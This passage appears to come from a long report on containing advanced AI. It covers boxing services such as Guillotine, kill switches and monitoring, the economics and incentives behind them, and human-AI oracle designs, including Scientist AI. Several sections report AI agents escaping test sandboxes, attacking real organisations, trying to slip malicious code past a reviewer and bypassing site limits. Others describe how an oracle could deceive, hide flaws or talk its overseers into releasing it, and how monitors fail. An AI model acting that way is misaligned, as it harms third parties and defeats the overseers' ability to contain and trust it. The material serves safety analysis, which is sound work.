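| Decapitation | They also damage the cables, so that somebody has to replace them |
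| Immolation | They destroy the equipment, for example by fire or flooding |

Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. An AI that had manipulated four of the seven therefore could not loosen the restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them. The supervising software can tighten the restrictions by itself but can never loosen them. If the software loses contact with the control room, the whole system goes offline.

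Each box would carry a digital certificate from a regulator and identify itself to any computer it contacted. Boxes would block connections to one another, because connected AIs might help each other improve. A provider with many customers would need this rule more than a single laboratory would.

The design leaves two large gaps for a provider to fill. First, it is for finished models already in use, so it would not contain a system that became dangerous during training. Second, the box can respond quickly and reliably once misbehaviour is detected, but Mickens and colleagues don't specify a detector. They mention several existing techniques that could serve, such as filtering the model's outputs or interrupting it when suspicious patterns appear inside it, but they think the best choice depends on the model. A provider would still have to work out how to detect misbehaviour accurately.

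### Why a developer would pay

The most obvious reason to buy a boxing service is to save money. Turchin estimates that a full containment system might take hundreds or thousands of people several years to build and cost billions of dollars, and that a new form of AI could make it obsolete immediately. If such a system cost $3 billion, forty customers could pay $75 million each and split the cost of updates too.

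A developer might also buy a box to limit its legal liability. Mickens and colleagues admit that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, and suggest that lawmakers offset this with a "safe harbor", a clause that reduces a company's liability if it followed best practice and still caused harm. This would only appeal to developers who would otherwise face heavy liability.

Even under heavy liability, a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a box cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 0.2%, and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The box is worth $180 billion to the world (1.8% of $10 trillion). But a developer with assets of $10 billion saves at most $180 million in expected losses, and one with $10 million saves at most $180,000. The threat of lawsuits would therefore give even rich companies far too little reason to buy the box, and poor companies would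 have almost none. Owners who believed the catastrophe would kill them too would pay more, but they are probably already careful.

Insurance could encourage developers to box their AI by making them pay each year for a remote risk. An insurer could charge less for a boxed system, as it does for a building with sprinklers, and could send its own inspectors. It could also pool the risks of many small companies. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so the premium would reflect only smaller accidents. An insurer might give a discount for a box that prevented those accidents even if it could not hold a much stronger AI.

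Controlling access to computing power is probably the best way to get other developers to box their AI. A cloud company could refuse to rent out large numbers of chips unless the customer's AI ran in an approved box, and a developer who could not get the chips elsewhere would have to agree. Anthropic already does something similar with access to its models. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to containment rules. By default, the tests must run in an isolated environment without internet access. Before starting, the testers should have the model probe the environment for weaknesses under close supervision. During the tests, a monitor should watch the model and end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

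### How much depends on the developers who refuse

The effect of a boxing service depends mostly on who does not buy it. Fifty projects with a 2% risk of catastrophe each have, by the decay formula, a 36% chance of all ending safely. Suppose that a service removes 90% of a customer's risk, leaving 0.2%. If forty of the fifty buy it, the chance of survival is

S = 0.998^40 × 0.98^10 ≈ 75%

If all fifty buy, it is 90%. But the developers who refuse are unlikely to be average, so the last column of the table assumes that ten careless developers start with a 5% risk each and are the last to buy.

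| Who buys the service | All start at 2% | Ten careless developers start at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36% | 27% |
| 40 developers | 75% | 55% |
| 40 developers, with a perfect box | 82% | 60% |
| 45 developers | 83% | 70% |
| All 50 developers | 90% | 88% |

Once forty developers have bought the service, the ten that refuse account for about 71% of the remaining risk if they are average and 86% if they are careless. Signing up five of them would reduce the risk slightly more than making the box perfect for the forty existing customers if the ten are average, and much more if they are careless. A provider that mainly wanted to reduce risk would therefore spend its money on recruiting reluctant developers, perhaps by offering them the service free, while one that wanted a profit would rather sell extra features to the forty who already pay.

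Turchin also warns that effective boxing gives less safety-oriented projects an advantage, because a boxed AI cannot gain the upper hand over an unboxed one. If the ten average developers who refuse boxing work twice as fast as the others and each complete two projects instead of one, the chance of survival falls from 75% to 62%.

Customers may become careless too. Turchin compares them to motorcyclists who ride faster because they wear helmets. If customers felt safe enough to run experiments five times as dangerous as before, each would carry a 1% risk even inside the box, and the chance of survival with forty customers would be 55%. If their experiments were ten times as dangerous, the service would achieve nothing. So the provider would have to control what customers do in the box as well as make the box strong.

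### When the provider intervenes

Under an ordinary service, the customer decides whether to act on a warning. In active boxing, an outside party watches other developers' systems and interrupts them itself. The term has no standard definition, but Turchin describes a similar idea, an "inverse containment system" that treats the whole outside world as the box. It would monitor computer networks for unusual activity and could switch off segments of the internet to stop an escaped AI.

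AI companies already use a form of active boxing on their own models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had introduced tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A boxing provider could run the same kind of monitor for many companies at once.

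The supervising AI would only need to recognise a few kinds of misbehaviour, and it could be allowed to stop a system but never to start or change one. Its worst mistake would then be to miss a danger or to interrupt harmless work. But even rare errors of the second kind could add up. If fifty customers each ran 1,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly stopped one in a thousand, it would interrupt fifty harmless tasks every day. Customers whose models helped to run hospitals or power stations would not accept that for long.

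Monitoring an AI during training is harder than monitoring a finished one. If the monitor ends every run it finds suspicious, and the AI learns from the runs that succeed, training may reward whatever behaviour the monitor misses. Anthropic modified its classifier for training to avoid giving the model this incentive. A provider would therefore need to know when a customer was training a model and have some influence over the training.

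Active boxing is easiest to justify when the developer agrees to it in advance. A contract could give the provider the right to pause a system without asking. But customers can usually cancel a contract, and a developer who is close to a breakthrough and tired of interruptions is the most likely to do so. The provider could require the customer to shut the system down before leaving, but unless it also owned the computers, it would need a court to enforce this.

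A law could stop developers from leaving a boxing service. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require a Guillotine-style box for any model that poses a "systemic risk", a category in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators would check remotely that the model was running on approved hardware and software. Auditors would visit to examine the casings and test the kill switches, much as inspectors do under nuclear treaties. Turchin's AI police would be a more intrusive version, controlled by a single state, with instruments in every capable research centre.

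Intervening without consent or legal authority is much more dangerous. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive, and doing it across a border could start a war. Turchin and colleagues recall an old proposal for "beneficial" computer viruses, which would spread by themselves and disable harmful ones. Researchers concluded that these would be no better than ordinary antivirus software, because the beneficial virus would spread much less than the harmful one and would do harm of its own.

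Turchin considers an AI equivalent of this idea. If an AI escaped, its owners could run a second copy with more resources and the single goal of stopping the first. He thinks the second copy would have little chance of catching up and that the attempt could start a war between AIs.

A government can authorise some interference with computers on its own territory. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of private computers without asking the owners. A similar warrant could let a provider shut down an unboxed AI in the country that issued it, but would have no force in another country that sheltered the project.

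### Usefulness, monopoly and secrets

An AI in a very secure box may be of little use to its owner. Turchin says that a well-isolated AI might be good only for abstract mathematics. A program that trades shares must act within a fraction of a second, and a research assistant needs to read new papers. Customers will therefore ask for exceptions, and each one weakens the box. A provider can limit the damage by approving connections one at a time, as Guillotine does, but it will still be under pressure to approve them because the customer is paying for the service.

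Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Competition between providers could also weaken protection. Turchin expects the simplest, cheapest and easiest system to become the most popular even if it protects less. Regulators could set a minimum standard for every provider, but they would need enough expertise to notice when a box formally met the standard but failed to contain the AI.

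A monopoly would avoid this race to the bottom, but it would give one company great power over the industry. It could raise prices, delay a developer it disliked, or favour its own products if it also built AI. Guillotine's voting rule adds to this danger because any three of the seven administrators could shut down a customer's system. The rule makes sense for stopping an AI, but a company could also stop a competitor by bribing only three people. Customers could ask for administrators from several organisations and for compensation after an unjustified shutdown.

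The provider would also hold many developers' secrets in one place, which would attract spies and thieves. Governments might not allow their most important companies to use a foreign provider, so the United States and China would probably have separate ones. Having separate providers would not matter much if both enforced the same rules, but neither country could easily check the other's boxes without inspections of the kind a treaty would provide.

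Sharing a single type of box does not necessarily lower the chance of survival. If all fifty developers use the same box, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes it worthless, the chance of survival is about 85%. If they used fifty different boxes, each with its own 10% chance of being worthless, it would be about 83%, because some of the boxes would almost certainly fail. The main problem with a single box is that attackers can concentrate on it. A person or AI that finds the flaw can use it against every customer before the provider has time to repair it.

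### What exists already

Nobody yet sells a complete boxing service, but outside evaluators provide part of one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. That is a large share of the best-known models, but an evaluator examines a model for a limited time, reports its findings, and has no control over the computers on which the developer continues to train and use the model.

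Cloud companies are in a better position to intervene because they own the machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks would mainly reveal who was renting the chips. A well-known company could pass them and still train a dangerous model, and a developer with its own data centre would avoid them.

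AI insurance is newer. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. That year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also began combining insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. These policies cover ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice to a customer. They could still create a group of professional auditors and a habit of reporting accidents, both of which a boxing service would need.

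### The containment failures of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed how boxes fail in practice. On July 23, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet by mistake. It found records suggesting this had happened and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

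The models had been running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet, and some attacked real organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

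This counts against the hope that specialists will do better, because the partner was an outside firm that built test environments for an AI company, which is close to what a boxing provider would do. A good provider would check its boxes more often than a laboratory with other priorities, but its mistakes would affect more customers.

AISI had deliberately given models internet access to make its tests realistic, and had switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who reviewed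 it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents did not break out of AISI's test environment or attack its internal systems. But some of them used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left in public, which suggests that a provider cannot keep its customers' AIs apart just by blocking direct connections between them. AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events under unusual conditions, and it could not be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. Anthropic thinks the models in its own incidents may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A provider therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that it has left the test and stop.

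OpenAI's case was the most worrying for the idea of boxing. In its August account, Anthropic mentions that OpenAI had disclosed an escape from a sealed environment in which nobody had left a connection open. Anthropic then searched the records of its own recent tests and found no models that had broken through a sandbox, though some had exploited setup mistakes. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several.

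The speed of detection varied widely. AISI's agents began their unauthorised activity on July 25, and a general security alert exposed it on July 28. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI concluded that it needed dedicated real-time monitoring of each test. A specialist provider could help most by supplying such monitoring, because a developer that only checks its records afterwards may find the problem months too late.

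In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions during tests and everyday internal use, submitting real forms on websites and working around the sites' restrictions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This shows that a developer will accept a tighter box after an embarrassing failure, at least for tests. Doing the same for a product whose customers expect it to use the web would be much more expensive.

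### Boxes for stronger systems

The usual remedy for an imperfect box is to add more layers. Turchin models his layers on those of nuclear power stations, which combine a safe design, constant monitoring, physical barriers and emergency measures outside the plant. He calculates that if each of thirty independent measures had a 90% chance of failing, all thirty would fail only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). But an AI that can defeat one software barrier will probably be good at defeating others, and one careless administrator can disable several at once. If the thirty measures were only as effective as five independent ones, they would all fail 59% of the time.

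Whether containment works also depends on how capable the AI is. Turchin guesses that it could work for a system about as capable as ten people working together, a figure he calls an intuitive bet, and that a system more capable than a thousand people would break most of the defences he lists. His boxes are meant to prevent an AI from becoming superintelligent, and he does not expect them to hold one that already is.

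Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could get worse. If it does, a provider will have to keep improving its monitors just to offer the same protection.

Turchin expects that even a good box would eventually fail if millions of AIs ran in such boxes for many years. He therefore advises people to use narrow AI for most work and to consult a fully general AI as rarely as possible.

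## Human-AI oracles: institutions advised by a question-answering AI

Turchin advises consulting a fully general AI as rarely as possible, but this advice doesn't specify who should consult it or about what. One possibility is a human-AI oracle, a group of people and AIs that work as one adviser. The AIs may be very intelligent, but they only answer questions. The people choose the questions, check the answers and take their conclusions to whoever has the power to act.

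The group would look for ways to stop dangerous AI elsewhere. It might ask the AI for a policy that two rival states could accept, a cheaper device for detecting secret training, or evidence strong enough to convince a government that a certain design is unsafe. Turchin and colleagues include organisations of people and AIs among the local solutions that could most safely spread worldwide. They refer to the researchers Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano for how these organisations might work.

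### One consultation from question to decision

Suppose that several states have banned training runs above 10^24 operations, and their inspectors need a way to check a data centre with 10,000 chips. The host government will not let foreigners read its code. A consultation could go like this:

1. A committee of engineers and diplomats writes the question: how can inspectors detect a forbidden run without seeing the code? They leave out anything the AI doesn't need, such as the names of officials.
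2. An operator with no say in the treaty puts the question to the oracle, which runs on a computer with no outside connection.
3. The oracle proposes a scheme. The data centre keeps a sealed record of its work, and inspectors repeat 100 random samples a year on their own machines.
4. A second group, which has had no contact with the oracle, checks the proposal. It does the same sum as for random checks under a treaty, finds that 100 samples would miss a forbidden run almost half the time, and recommends 580.
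5. A red team, whose job is to defeat the scheme, hides a forbidden run in a small test facility, and inspectors try to find it.
6. Governments decide whether to adopt the scheme. If they do, their inspectors carry it out and their courts, diplomats or armies deal with violations.

Anyone can catch the mistake in the third step by repeating the sum, but omissions are much harder to catch. If the oracle has worked out how a cheater could forge the sealed record and does not mention it, every sentence in its answer may still be true. The checkers will notice the omission only if somebody on the red team thinks of the same trick.

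### Controls on a single oracle

The best-known analysis of oracles is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent AI to follow their own values, which would take a lot of detail to describe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

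Besides physical isolation, the companion paper suggests several controls. The operators could reset the oracle after each run so that it cannot carry a plan from one consultation to the next. They could also test a random sample of its answers. They would ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. They would choose which answers to test after the oracle had given them, so that it could not behave well only when tested.

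Random tests are good at exposing frequent lies. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all true, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are false. But if the oracle tells one lie in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of finding it. Restricting the questions to ones that people can solve also excludes those for which they most need a superintelligent adviser.

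Another control is to let the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer contains at most 1.6 bits of information, so 1,000 answers contain about as much as 200 characters of ordinary text. That leaves little room for persuasion, although the oracle could still steer people by choosing what to say yes to. Designing an inspection scheme this way would also be tedious.

The operators could also put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. To lie without being exposed, an oracle would have to predict which false answer the others will give, and telling the truth may be the easiest way to agree with them. The method works best for questions with many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any oracles that lie will agree. The operators therefore have to choose between short answers, which limit persuasion, and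 longer ones, which make lies easier to expose.

### Dividing a question into checkable parts

Christiano proposed a way to check answers that nobody could judge as a whole. In his method, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant and combines the results. Engineers then train a new assistant to directly give the answers this slow team would have given, and the person repeats the process with the better assistant. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the method's assumption that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small tasks, each of which somebody can do without understanding the rest. Ought called this factored cognition.

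The committee in the example could split "Will this inspection scheme work?" into questions about the speed of the chips, the number of samples, the seals on the record and the ways to cheat. An engineer who knows nothing about treaties could check the answer about chip speed, and a statistician could check the one about samples.

Small errors add up, however. If an answer depends on 100 parts and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. If a checker corrects nine out of ten errors, this rises to 90%. Some problems also lose something essential when people divide them. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Only about 5% of the resulting summaries were as good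 as an average human one. Models have improved greatly since then, but an inspection scheme could still have a weakness in how two sound parts fit together, which nobody is assigned to check.

Dividing questions also uses more consultations. If the committee splits a question into five parts, then splits every new part into five for three more rounds, it has 781 questions, counting the original, instead of one. This would defeat the purpose of consulting a powerful AI rarely, unless people or weaker AIs answered most of the small questions.

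### Useful answers from untrusted machines

Drexler argues that people don't need to trust an AI to use its answers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides large projects into four kinds of work. AI models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps. Other systems monitor the budget and results and report to people. Large organisations already work roughly this way, and can do things that no individual member could.

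The safety comes from the arrangement, because one honest critic can expose a deceptive proposal. If each of five critics has an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. But extra critics don't help if they all have the same blind spot. The safety also depends on the AIs not colluding.

Critics can be wrong too. If each of the five wrongly objects to 20% of sound plans, about two thirds of sound plans will face at least one mistaken objection. People then have to decide which objections to believe, and they may understand the subject less well than any of the machines. Drexler's scheme therefore works better when people can settle a dispute by checking a calculation or testing real equipment than when the question is, for example, whether a foreign leader will keep a promise.

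Drexler concludes from this that many safety researchers are wrong to assume that nobody can use highly capable AI without catastrophic risk until alignment is solved. He also wants defences against careless or malicious people who build their own AI. A human-AI oracle could help design those defences, but somebody would still have to put them in place.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, hopes to build an oracle with no hidden goals. In 2025 he described a design called Scientist AI and founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. It aims to maximise the AI's intelligence while restricting the other two.

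Developers usually train language models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that imitation can copy human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards for approval encourage a model to influence people instead of informing them. Their design has three stages:

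1. Software turns the training text into statements and labels most of them as claims that somebody made. "A minister said that the site is a steelworks" is a fact about the minister, and leaves open what the site is. Only measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as facts.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given the evidence. For hard questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges these as well.
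3. A separate program, which people can inspect, decides whether to release the answer.

In symbols, the Predictor's estimate Q should approximate a probability calculated by Bayes' rule:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is its context and D is the training data. If the evidence gives a 70% chance that a building is a hidden data centre, the AI should answer 70%, whatever officials will do when they hear it. To achieve this, the developers follow a rule called consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it.

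The release program uses the Predictor to estimate the danger of each answer. It compares the odds of a specified harm if it gives the answer with the odds if it withholds it. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the answer raises the odds about tenfold, and a program that allows at most a twofold increase would withhold it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presents this as the kind of assurance to expect from a system that may withhold what it knows but won't lie.

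Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause the harms they have in mind, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plot needed 20 particular wrong answers, and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. Real errors would not be independent, and the paper's proof is more general, but the intuition is similar in that coordinated deception is rare among possible Predictors and training does not favour it.

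The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI* describes a long-standing objection that any intelligent system has to select a few correct beliefs from many wrong ones, so it already has a goal. Bengio and colleagues could reply that selecting beliefs because they fit a fixed set of data is different from selecting them for their effects. This reply is good as long as the data stay fixed, but an oracle that chose its own experiments might benefit from more equipment and fewer interruptions, which a dangerous agent would also want.

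The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built around the Predictor. It also measures safety against what the data imply, which may be wrong. If nobody has recorded a certain way of cheating on a training limit, an honest Scientist AI could confidently recommend a scheme that fails. A single such error could matter a great deal if every country adopted the scheme.

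LawZero has published more theory than working technology. Bengio and colleagues specify what the first stage must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the July paper also proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In a study of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, LawZero's researchers disturbed the models' internal calculations in two ways, one common in training and the other sometimes used when a model is running. The models could learn to tell the two apart. The researchers discuss whether this could let models recognise that they are in training. If so, testing an oracle before trusting it would be less reliable.

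Funding for larger experiments is now arriving. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* says LawZero reportedly raised an initial US$30 million from donors. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero expects to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AIs, so Scientist AI could serve as a monitor for a boxing service.

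### Why a limit of 1,000 questions may not be enough

Even without a new design, people can reduce the risk by asking the oracle fewer questions. For example, Turchin suggests that people who want a life-extending drug ask the oracle once to write a narrow program that searches for such drugs, instead of asking about drugs one by one.

In Turchin's example, each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, so a limit of 1,000 questions keeps the total risk to about 10%. This assumes that disasters happen at random, but a hostile oracle would not cause them at random. It could answer honestly while lying was risky, and deceive people when a question gave it a real opportunity.

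Suppose there is a 10% chance that the oracle is hostile, and that 1% of questions give a hostile oracle an opportunity to cause a disaster. The chance of survival is then

S = 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| Questions | Chance of no disaster if errors are random | Chance of no disaster if the oracle may be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
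| 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost zero | 90.0% |

Limiting the number of questions is very effective against random errors, but it helps against a hostile oracle only if people ask very few. A hostile oracle will almost certainly have had a chance to do harm by the thousandth question, so a limit of 1,000 is little better than a limit of a million. Withholding the kinds of question that give it that chance would be better, if anybody could recognise them.

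Turchin accepts a version of this point. He uses IQ as a rough scale and suggests that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without taking over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question. His calculation therefore applies to oracles between these extremes, and nobody knows at what level an oracle becomes dangerous.

Showing that the error rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 is also hard. To be 95% confident from tests alone, people would have to observe about 30,000 answers without a fatal error. That is thirty times as many answers as the limit allows, so the tests would have to be run where a fatal error could do no damage. The test questions would also have to be similar enough to the real ones for the results to apply.

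Commercial use makes such a limit almost irrelevant. A 90% chance of no disaster over a million questions would require a fatal error rate of about 1 in 9.5 million. If a popular product answered a billion questions a day, the same chance over one year would require a rate of about 1 in 3.5 trillion. A small institution could keep to a strict budget of questions, but a company that earns money from each answer has a strong incentive not to.

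### Answers that manipulate people or fulfil themselves

An oracle can act only through what it tells people, but that may be enough to persuade them to release it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade volunteers to let him out, though they would receive $10 if they refused. He succeeded in three of five attempts. An advanced oracle would have much better arguments, and could offer a world without poverty, war or disease.

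The oracle could also give people a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw, or become so useful to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. In the consultation about training limits, the obvious place for a hidden flaw is the software that seals the data centre's records. If every country installed that software on the oracle's advice, one deception could disable inspections everywhere. The countries could reduce this danger by asking the oracle for a specification and having their own engineers write the software, but this would take longer and lead to more human mistakes.

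Even a harmless oracle can mislead people when its forecasts change what they do. Suppose governments ask how likely a rival is to leave a treaty this year. If the oracle forecasts 10%, they stay calm, and the rival leaves with a probability of 10%. If it forecasts 95%, they prepare sanctions and air strikes, and the frightened rival leaves with a probability of 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the 95% forecast has a lower expected squared error, a common measure of accuracy, at 0.0475 compared with 0.09. Training that rewarded the oracle for a low error would therefore favour the forecast that makes the rival more likely to leave.

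Consequence invariance should remove this incentive, but it does not determine which of two accurate forecasts the oracle should give. The governments could ask what the rival would do if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one right answer, but the answer describes a situation that no longer holds once the governments have read it and reacted.

### Do people and AI work better together?

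For some tasks, people add nothing by choosing the questions and checking the answers, although the scheme assumes they do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also worked less well for making decisions than for creating something.

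Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, but later studies found similar problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some of the models' users left out important facts, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. A committee of specialists would ask better questions than patients do, but it too may not know which facts matter in a problem that nobody has solved before.

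People also find it hard to reject wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave doctors trained in using AI some AI advice on six cases, and planted mistakes in half of the advice for one group. That group scored 73%, while doctors whose advice had no planted mistakes scored 85%.

A large study in Kenya was more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) analysed 39,849 patient visits to clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked for possible mistakes but left them in control of the treatment. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The study didn't test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better without the clinicians.

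Other AIs could help people check the oracle's answers, but they may also struggle when the oracle is much stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, used games to estimate how often a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, the weaker one succeeded about 52% of the time when judging debates but only about 10% of the time when looking for a hidden flaw in code. The code result is discouraging for anyone who wants an oracle to write the inspectors' software.

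None of these studies tested an institution that could spend weeks on one answer, run experiments and pay people to try to prove it wrong. Such an institution should do better than a doctor with a few minutes per case. But the evidence suggests that its members should rely on calculations, trials and red teams wherever they can, because their own impression of whether an answer is right will be of little use once the AI knows more than they do.

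Another reason to keep people involved, even when they reduce accuracy, is that they are the only part of the system that could stop the AI if its goals turned out to be wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a committee with the AI is right 90% of the time, replacing the committee would halve the number of mistakes but remove this safeguard. A hospital might sensibly choose accuracy, but an organisation that deals with existential risk may prefer more ordinary mistakes in return for a better chance of avoiding a fatal one.

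### The pressure to turn oracles into agents

The people in a human-AI oracle make it slower and sometimes less accurate. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this gives developers a strong incentive to let the AI act on its own. An agent can finish a task without waiting for someone to read its advice. It can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. A company that insists on an oracle would therefore lose customers to one that sells an agent.

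The market has largely developed as Gwern predicted. LawZero says the leading companies increasingly focus on generalist agents, and is itself researching ways to extend Scientist AI into agents. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio considers autonomous action the central threat. He pointed to an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

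Some supporters of oracles draw the opposite conclusion from this pressure. They argue that somebody will always want to build a more powerful and less safe AI, so the world has to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles are a good place to stop. A rule that general AI may only display text on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check compliance. Permitting "low-impact" or "obedient" agents would lead to endless disputes about what those words mean.

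They also think a ban on agents would be harder for one person to break. If a laboratory has a powerful agent that asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee might only have to delete the part that asks. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Progress could continue under such a ban, because people could ask one oracle for advice on designing the next.

The rule would be simple, but the technical barrier to building an agent now looks low. Developers can turn a language model into an agent with a fairly short program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it. An auditor who found only text on a screen would still have to check that nobody had connected such a program elsewhere. Governments would also have to take agents away from businesses that already depend on them, which is much harder than persuading people not to start using them.

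Even if nobody changes the software, officials may stop questioning an oracle whose advice has been good for years, partly because anyone who overrules it will be blamed if things go wrong. Some air defence systems already give their operators only seconds to accept or reject a computer's plan. An institution could guard against unquestioning acceptance by regularly inserting false recommendations and checking whether its officials reject them.

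### Advice without enforcement

A human-AI oracle might discover how to detect hidden training runs but still be unable to prevent them, because it has no police, army or authority over other laboratories. Its advice can solve the problem globally only if governments or companies follow it. Bengio told AFP, the news agency behind the Korea Times report, that the power of AI must be governed through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

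The oracle could help to create some of these. It could look for treaty terms that leave every government better off, predict which objections would block them, or find ways to make inspections so cheap that refusing them would look suspicious. It could also find a convincing demonstration of danger, which people might trust more than an argument because they could repeat it themselves. But consulting the oracle carefully and persuading others takes time, and other laboratories' projects add to the risk in the meantime.

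A state that owned an oracle and wanted a decisive strategic advantage could ask it how to build weapons instead of how to draft treaties, and an honest oracle without a strong guardrail would answer accurately. Putting the oracle under an international institution would make this less likely if members from rival countries had to approve every question. However, a government that disliked the questions they agreed on could build its own oracle.

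## Many limited AIs: mutual policing and cheap substitutes for dangerous systems

A human-AI oracle can use several AIs to check one another's advice. Some authors would extend this idea to enforcement by having a large population of AIs restrain any member that becomes dangerous. Others hope to make most enforcement unnecessary by selling limited AI so cheaply that few people would bother to build dangerous systems.

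### An immune system made of AIs

Turchin and colleagues compare a network of AIs to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from multiplying without limit. The AIs would constantly watch one another and run a joint police force. Together they would be far more intelligent than any single member that went rogue.

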